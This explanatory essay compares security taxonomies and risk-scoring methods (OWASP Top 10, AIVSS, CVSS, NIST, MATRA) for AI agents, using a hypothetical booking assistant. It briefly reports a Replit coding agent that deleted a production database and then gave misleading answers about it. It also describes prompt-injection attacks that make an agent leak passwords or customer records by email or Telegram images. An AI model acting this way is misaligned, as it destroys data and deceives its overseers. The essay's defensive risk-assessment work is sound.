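- A model that complies with a disguised request for weapons instructions has an alignment failure, which testers measure by how often it happens.

Under this scheme, a developer who records prompt injection as a vulnerability and relies on a code scanner would probably miss it. But even Yang and colleagues vary their labels, listing prompt injection among the highest-severity "risks" in one passage and indirect prompt injection among "weaknesses" in another.

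### What goes wrong when a list mixes causes, routes and harms

The agentic Top 10 contains several kinds of item. The table below sorts its entries roughly by Sotiropoulos's short definitions, though some could reasonably go in another row.

| Kind of item | Entries |
| --- | --- |
| Attack technique | Agent Goal Hijack; Human-Agent Trust Exploitation |
| Weakness | Identity & Privilege Abuse; Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
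| Route | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities; Memory & Context Poisoning |
| Step in an attack, or its effect | Tool Misuse & Exploitation; Unexpected Code Execution; Cascading Failures |
| Threat source | Rogue Agents |

Overlapping entries can lead to double counting. In the booking assistant's password leak, the fraudster hijacks the agent's goal, the agent misuses its email tool, and it can do so because it has more permissions than it needs. An analyst could record the leak under three entries and report three problems, although moving the password would stop it. OWASP acknowledges the overlap in its AIVSS document and says some repetition is intentional because many real examples share the same causes. For example, the document's entry on tool misuse covers impersonated tools, weak authentication and missing logs, although it also has separate entries for supply chains, access control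 and untraceability.

Mixed lists can also have gaps that are hard to see. Untraceability has an entry in AIVSS but no obvious counterpart among the ten agentic entries. Accidents are also hard to place in these lists. Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent is a coding agent from Replit. The agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. His short definition refers to "compromised or malicious agents", but no attacker had compromised this agent, and whether it was malicious is at least debatable. A developer who read only the definition might not plan for a well-meant request that leads to similar damage.

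The most serious drawback is that the items can't be meaningfully ranked against each other. For the 2026 LLM list, OWASP gathered 7,714 real incidents and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. In the ranking, it gave these incidents a quarter of the weight and practitioners' votes three quarters. Prompt injection came first, but on incident counts alone it would have been outside the top ten.

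OWASP says fewer successful prompt injections reach public databases because security teams work hard to prevent them. That may be right, but the way analysts classify incidents could produce the same result. Suppose instructions in emails make ten assistants leak customer records they didn't need access to. An analyst could file all ten incidents under Prompt Injection (the technique), Excessive Agency (the flaw) or Sensitive Information Disclosure (the harm). If each incident counts only once, the chosen entry gets all ten. The harm is often known before the technique, so this way of counting would tend to undercount techniques.

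Prompt Injection is first on the 2026 list and Excessive Agency third. Respan describes Excessive Agency as the vulnerability that lets damaging actions happen, whatever made the model misbehave. Ranking one above the other makes little sense when both can contribute to the same incident. The rankings in OWASP's lists for agents also seem inconsistent. Agent Goal Hijack is first in the agentic Top 10, but the similar "Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation" is last in AIVSS, which is ordered by severity as judged by experts. Part of the reason may be that AIVSS puts tool misuse first and counts many attacks that begin with injected instructions as tool misuse.

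### Several labels for each threat

Li and colleagues' matrix, which pairs each entry point with an impact, is one remedy. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, published in September, go further. They reviewed 66 studies from 2022 to 2026 and sorted the threats into 32 families, each with four sets of labels:

T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩

S is the part of the system that the threat affects, such as memory or tools. B is the boundary where hostile information or authority enters or spreads. P is the security property that the attack violates, and A is the arrangement of agents in which researchers have tested it. Each set can contain several labels. Direct and indirect prompt injection are "mechanisms" in the "Instruction/Intent Hijacking" family.

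The booking assistant's password leak could have these labels.

| Set | Labels for the password leak |
| --- | --- |
| Affected surface (S) | Reasoning and planning; action and tools |
| Boundary (B) | Agent–tool, because the email arrives through the mail tool |
| Violated property (P) | Goal integrity; action and authorisation integrity; confidentiality |
| Architecture (A) | Single agent |

An analyst can now count the leak once and still find it by searching for either the route or the harm.

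The labels also show when two results are not comparable. Baek and colleagues apply them to three tests. In AgentDojo, hostile instructions reach an agent through a tool's output, and the testers check whether the agent carries out the attacker's task. In AiTM, an attacker alters messages between agents to change their answers to exam questions. MAMA also involves messages between agents, but it measures how much invented personal data an attacker recovers. Agents arranged in a chain were particularly vulnerable in AiTM, yet chains were generally among the arrangements that leaked less in MAMA. These results don't conflict, because AiTM concerns redirected behaviour and MAMA concerns confidentiality, but they could easily seem to if both tests were filed under "attacks between agents".

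Baek and colleagues then examined 22 studies that had attacked agents experimentally and released material such as code or test prompts. Sixteen of the studies tested single agents and six tested groups. Most of the evidence concerned prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Human oversight, governance and attacks that persist across sessions received less attention. The researchers also looked at 11 benchmarks, but ten came from the same 22 studies, so those ten are not independent evidence. They caution that their findings describe these studies and not the whole field.

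Their taxonomy leaves some of the lists' problems unsolved. It puts "environmental instruction injection" (hiding instructions in content the agent observes) and indirect prompt injection in different families, although the two are hard to tell apart. All three studies cited for the first are also cited for the second. Anyone who counted attacks by family would therefore count some twice, and the researchers say that their three broad groups of families are not mutually exclusive. The labels also don't record the order of events, so they can't show that the email came before the tool call. The taxonomy has no label for the underlying weakness or for who could fix it, which are the substantive points in the disagreement over prompt injection.

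### The case for familiar names

Defenders of the Top 10 lists can reply that this criticism mistakes the lists' purpose. OWASP (2025) presents the agentic list as an accessible format and "a clear starting point", and Sotiropoulos calls it a compass for the top risks. A developer who has read about prompt injection in the news will search for that name, not for "Instruction/Intent Hijacking". The lists also have a large readership. OWASP (2026) reports more than 10,000 downloads of the 2026 LLM list in the first 48 hours.

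In 2026, OWASP put attacks hidden in images and audio under Prompt Injection because it judged that adding narrow categories would fragment its short list for no gain. It also distinguishes Misinformation, where the model's output is wrong, from Improper Output Handling, where other software uses the output unsafely. The new edition maps its entries to ATLAS, CWE and NIST's frameworks for readers who need more precision.

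This is a good defence of the lists as an introduction, but a weaker one when people use them to count, score or certify. OWASP describes its documents as guidance, but Respan notes that auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline anyway. The numbers also change between editions, so LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026. The booking platform's developer can sensibly use the Top 10 to choose what to read about, and can add "LLM01:2026" to the incident log as a search tag alongside the separate fields for route and impact.

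## How the distinctions enter a risk assessment of an agent

What the booking platform's developer should fix first depends on what this particular assistant can reach and who might attack it. The developer can't work that out from a ranked list of familiar names. A risk assessment addresses the question, and it uses the security terms at different points.

### NIST's risk model

NIST arranges the terms in a sequence. A threat source initiates a threat event, which exploits a vulnerability and causes harm, or "adverse impact". Predisposing conditions and security controls affect how likely the event is to succeed.

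| Element | What the analyst assesses | In the booking assistant's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat source | Capability, intent and targeting | A dishonest customer who wants other customers' details |
| Threat event | How likely someone is to initiate it | The customer sends a support email with hidden instructions |
| Vulnerability | Severity | The assistant may obey the email, and it can read every customer's record |
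| Predisposing conditions | How widespread they are | Reading strangers' emails is part of the assistant's job |
| Security controls | Effectiveness | The sandbox is off |
| Adverse impact | Degree of harm | Customers' personal details leak |

Organisations typically estimate likelihood in three steps:

1. They estimate how likely it is that somebody will initiate the event, or that it will happen by accident.
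2. They estimate how likely the event is to cause harm once it has begun.
3. They combine the two estimates into an overall likelihood.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a customer will try to steal other customers' details in the next year, and a 40% chance that such an attempt would work. Multiplying these gives a likelihood of 4% for the year. NIST's model doesn't specify a formula for combining the two, but it ties the likelihood to a stated period. If an event is almost certain to happen in that period, the analyst may also consider how often it will happen.

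An attack success rate helps estimate the chance that an attempt works. Estimating how many customers will try requires different evidence.

NIST also warns against matching each threat with exactly one vulnerability. There may be too many of both, and pairing them tends to force the analyst into a level of detail that may not be useful. The password leak, for example, depends on several weaknesses at once. One of these, the assistant's readiness to obey emails, could also lead to stolen records, deleted bookings or fraudulent messages. An analyst who listed them in pairs would have to repeat the same weakness in every row or leave out some of the harms. NIST suggests using threat scenarios to overcome some of these problems.

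### From assets to attack trees in MATRA

Van hamme and colleagues based MATRA on NIST's guide. The analyst first maps how data moves through the system to identify the assets and trust boundaries. The business then rates the harm it would suffer if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. A Low rating means limited harm and an easy recovery, Moderate means noticeable losses that take effort to repair, and High means major disruption or losses from which the business might never recover.

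The risk assessment of the booking assistant covers four threat sources: a malicious customer with low capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider who plants instructions on web pages, and accidents. It includes nine impact scenarios, derived from seven assets.

| Scenario | Property harmed | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone steals the keys to outside services | Confidentiality | High |
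| The assistant sends unauthorised messages | Integrity | High |
| Source code or passwords leak from the workspace | Confidentiality | High |
| Someone corrupts the assistant's long-term memory | Integrity | Moderate |
| Heavy database queries disrupt bookings and payments | Availability | High |
| Someone steals customers' details and bookings | Confidentiality | High |
| A changed setting weakens the assistant's security | Integrity | High |
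| Booking or invoice records become corrupted | Integrity | High |
| Customers receive fraudulent messages from the assistant | Confidentiality and integrity | High |

Since eight of the nine have the same impact rating, any ranking of them depends almost entirely on likelihood.

The analyst draws an attack tree for each scenario to estimate its likelihood. The tree has the harm at the top, followed by the objectives an attacker must achieve, the techniques for achieving each one, and the vectors available in the system. For example, a malicious customer who wants to steal customers' details has to take control of the model and get the data out.

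| Objective | Vector | Chance of success by default | Chance of success with a network sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control the model | Instructions hidden in an attachment to a support email | High | High |
| Get the data out | A command that contacts an outside server | High | Low |
| Get the data out | An email | High | High |
| Get the data out | An image in a Telegram reply, which loads automatically | High | High |
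| Get the data out | A link in a Telegram reply, which the developer must click | Moderate | Moderate |

(Van hamme and colleagues use "vector" for outgoing channels too.)

These ratings reflect the controls in place but not the attacker's skill. The analyst therefore also rates how well the attacker's capability fits the skill each vector requires, and uses a table to combine the two ratings into an overall likelihood. For example, a low-capability customer has a Moderate fit with a vector that needs moderate skill. The overall likelihood is then High if no control impedes the attack and Low if an effective one does.

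### The rule for likelihood, and the scores for data theft

MATRA combines the vectors with this rule:

scenario likelihood = minimum over objectives of (maximum over vectors for that objective)

The analyst takes the maximum likelihood across the vectors for each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. The likelihood of the whole attack is then the minimum across objectives, since the attacker must achieve all of them and the hardest one limits the attack. The analyst combines this likelihood with impact into a risk score from 1 to 9, which works like multiplying two ratings from 1 (Low) to 3 (High).

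Van hamme and colleagues report these results for the theft of customer data.

| Configuration | Control the model | Get the data out | Scenario likelihood | Impact | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | High | High | High | High | 9 (Very High) |
| Network sandbox | High | High | High | High | 9 (Very High) |
| Email allow-list and output sanitisation added | High | Low | Low | High | 3 (Moderate) |

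The sandbox doesn't change the score because email and the Telegram image can still carry data out. An email allow-list restricts whom the assistant can write to, and output sanitisation removes or rewrites web addresses that contain encoded data. The likelihood of injection stays High throughout because the assistant has to read customers' emails.

The score of 3 looks optimistic for this attacker. An allow-list that lets the assistant answer support emails would normally include the malicious customer's address, so the assistant could send them other people's records in an ordinary reply. To prevent that, the developer would also need to check the contents of replies or limit which records the assistant can see while writing them. The browser also runs outside the sandbox, and neither new control clearly stops the assistant from sending data through it.

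The score also depends on the skill ratings. If one of the ways out needs little skill, even a low-capability customer has a High fit with it. An effective control then reduces its likelihood only to Moderate, and the risk would be 6.

MATRA is what NIST calls a semi-quantitative method, in which the numbers have no fixed meaning outside the assessment. The fall from 9 to 3 therefore does not show that expected losses fell by two-thirds.

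MATRA mostly leaves out the number of attempts. The analyst excludes threat sources with no credible motive or access, then rates how easily the remaining ones could succeed. A business with 50 customers and one with 50,000 could therefore get the same score, although the larger one is more likely to have a dishonest customer.

### A mistaken update with no attacker

In another scenario, the developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The assistant writes a valid database command but leaves out the payment condition, so it cancels the paid bookings too. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment program attempts refunds, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue.

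Van hamme and colleagues use a similar tree for accidents. The model has to make a mistake, and the mistake has to change the data. They rate the chance of a mistake as Moderate, with no control that reduces it. The chance that a mistake changes the data is High, because the assistant can write to the whole database. The lower of the two ratings is Moderate and the impact is High, which gives a risk of 6. If the assistant used a read-only database account, the chance that a mistake changes the data would fall to Low and the risk to 3.

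A read-only account would also stop the assistant from carrying out the developer's request correctly. It suits an assistant that only looks things up. For one that has to make changes, Van hamme and colleagues suggest asking a person to confirm each change before it becomes permanent. The developer should also remove the database password from the workspace file, or the assistant might still be able to write to the database.

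The High impact rating is debatable. Van hamme and colleagues rate accidental damage to the database as Moderate and deliberate damage as High, and their method gives a scenario the highest rating for any threat source. Using the accidental rating, the risk would fall from 4 to 2. The read-only account would still help, but the accident would look less urgent than other scenarios.

Instead of rating the likelihood Moderate, the developer could measure it by giving the assistant similar requests on a copy of the database. Suppose the assistant gets 1% of them wrong, and the developer makes 250 such requests a year. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in the year is about 92%. A rating of Moderate could describe a single request or the whole year, so the analyst should say which.

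### Testing the rule with probabilities

MATRA uses categories, but putting probabilities into its rule shows what the rule leaves out. Suppose an attacker has three independent ways to get data out, each with a 0.3 chance of success, and tries them all. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 0.66

The rule takes the highest of the three, which is 0.3. Blocking one of them would reduce the real chance to 0.51, but the rule would still give 0.3.

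The minimum, by contrast, overstates the attacker's chance of success. If an attacker must achieve two independent objectives and has a 0.5 chance of achieving each, the chance of achieving both is 0.25, but the rule gives 0.5. The two errors can partly cancel out. In the table below, the attacker has a 0.5 chance of controlling the model and a 0.3 chance of succeeding with each way out.

| Ways to get data out | MATRA's rule | Probability if all are independent |
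| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The rule is therefore most likely to understate the risk for an agent with many tools. Treating the three ways out as independent is also a strong assumption, because a model that refuses to email customer records will probably refuse to put them in a Telegram image too. If all three always succeeded or failed together, 0.3 would be correct.

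Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. They therefore consider all the feasible vectors together, as well as the easiest path. This "full attack surface" view should reveal a system with many comparable ways in or out. They say it only partly solves the problem, and they leave a formal method for combining uncertain paths to future work.

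They also acknowledge these limits:

- The trees can include only attacks that the analyst knows about or finds in published catalogues.
- The likelihoods rely on expert judgement. Coarse scales and a visible rating for each part of the tree make that judgement easier to check, but don't remove it.
- They have applied the method to only one single-agent system.
- It doesn't cover threats specific to privacy.

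Another limitation is that the nine scenarios get separate scores, although one can lead to another. For example, a leaked database password makes the theft of customers' details more likely. NIST advises analysts to consider such links when they combine risks, and notes that the total harm can exceed the worst single case if several risks occur together.

Measured success rates could replace some of the expert judgement. In *ATAG*, Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) draw attack graphs for multi-agent systems and use published attack success rates as likelihoods. They multiply the likelihoods of steps that must all succeed, and take the highest likelihood where an attacker has alternatives. Multiplying avoids the problem with MATRA's minimum when the steps are independent, but taking the highest still ignores the other alternatives.

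When Gandhi and colleagues published the method, their database had only 44 records, which covered 37 model versions and came from three papers and their own attacks. Those success rates may also not apply to the booking assistant. They estimate an agent's impact by counting its interactions, which is a rough guide at best, because an agent connected only to a bank account could do more damage than one connected to five calendars.

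### Why a CVSS score is not a risk score

A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, and NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* page says that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". A flaw scored 9.3 may therefore pose less risk than one scored 6.0. Suppose two businesses run the same flawed assistant, one with 50,000 customers' records and a public support address, and the other with invented data on an isolated computer. The base score is the same for both, but only the first business has much to lose.

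The security company Rapid7 (2023) explains that only the organisation using a product can supply the missing context. The Threat metrics cover how far exploitation has progressed, and the Environmental metrics cover the particular installation. A score that includes both, labelled CVSS-BTE, comes much closer to measuring risk. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), an analyst who leaves these metrics blank still gets a complete score based on default values. The label is worth checking because the number alone doesn't show whether anyone considered the installation.

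Even a CVSS-BTE score doesn't estimate how many people will attack this business in the next year. The word "severity" can also mislead, because in NIST's risk guide it means the relative importance of fixing a vulnerability, which depends on the context. The assistant's flaw can therefore have a different severity for each of the two businesses in a NIST assessment, even though its CVSS base score is the same for both.

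### What AIVSS adds for agents

AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents, starts with the CVSS base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. OWASP argues that an SQL injection flaw is worse in an agent that can read a database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor than in a passive reporting tool. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the latest version to 19 March. It uses two formulas:

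uplift = (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS score = (B + uplift) × M

- B is the CVSS 4.0 base score.
- F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They are autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself.
- T is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit.
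- M is 1.00 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually change an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The harm is small and the attack is difficult, so the base score is 2.1. The factors add up to 6.5, including the maximum for memory and unpredictability and zero for tools. With a proof of concept and no mitigation, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, about 4.98. Adding this to the base score gives a final score of 7.1, in the High band.

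When the uplift is large, OWASP advises developers to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. Here, restricting the agent enough to reduce the factors from 6.5 to 3 would lower the score to 4.4.

The formula gives odd results for very low and very high base scores. A flaw with a base score of 0, meaning that it does no harm, would still score 6.3 in the same agent. A flaw with a base score of 9.4 can gain at most 0.6, so it gets nearly the same score in a fully autonomous agent as in a heavily restricted one. In practice, restricting the agent might also lower the base score by limiting the harm the flaw can do. Seven of OWASP's ten examples fall in the Critical band, and OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so the scores give little help in choosing among those seven.

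The evidence for the weights is weak. All ten factors count equally, although autonomy and opacity, for example, could easily differ in importance. OWASP says the framework's designers chose the mitigation value of 0.67 by consensus. It calls the value "provisional" and says it will adjust it as organisations report results.

In December 2025, OWASP asked contributors to rank its ten agent risks. The average rankings differed by at most 31% of the possible range, which OWASP takes as support for a scoring method with several weighted factors. But the averages would also be close if the experts disagreed and their rankings cancelled out. Contributors ranked the risks, not the ten factors in the formula, so the survey can't show how much each factor should count. They also ranked goal manipulation among the three most severe risks, while the example of it has the lowest of the ten AIVSS scores.

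AIVSS therefore seems more useful as a checklist of what makes an agent dangerous than as a precise measure. Like CVSS, it doesn't estimate how often anyone will attack a particular business.

### Which remedy acts on which term

The developer can choose among remedies more easily by asking which part of the sequence each one changes.

| Remedy | What it mainly changes | For the booking assistant | What it leaves |
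| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redesign | The weakness | The assistant drafts replies and a person sends them | The person may approve a bad draft |
| Patch | The vulnerability in a particular version | An update repairs a confirmation step that an attacker could bypass | Flaws elsewhere in the assistant |
| Detection | The exploit, or an attack in progress | A filter blocks known hostile emails, and an alarm reports unusual database queries | Reworded emails, and harm done before anyone responds |
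| Closing a route | The attack vector or outgoing channel | The software removes images and links from Telegram replies | Other ways in and out |
| Cutting permissions | What someone can do by exploiting the vulnerability | The assistant sees only the records of the customer it is answering | Misuse of that customer's own records |

Some remedies fit more than one row. NIST points out that an organisation can also redesign its work so that the work continues when a system is compromised. If the developer kept a separate daily copy of the bookings, a corrupted database would do less harm, but the assistant would be just as easy to hijack.

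Analysts should also avoid counting the same benefit twice. MATRA treats the read-only database account as reducing likelihood and leaves the impact of corrupted records at High. Another analyst might lower the impact instead, because the account limits the damage. Either approach can work, but lowering both ratings for the same reason would understate the remaining risk.

None of these remedies removes the threat, and detecting hostile emails would not have prevented the mistaken cancellation, which involved no hostile email. Permissions are therefore a good place for the developer to start. If the assistant can't change bookings while it answers support emails, neither a fraudster's instructions nor the model's own mistake can make it delete a booking.
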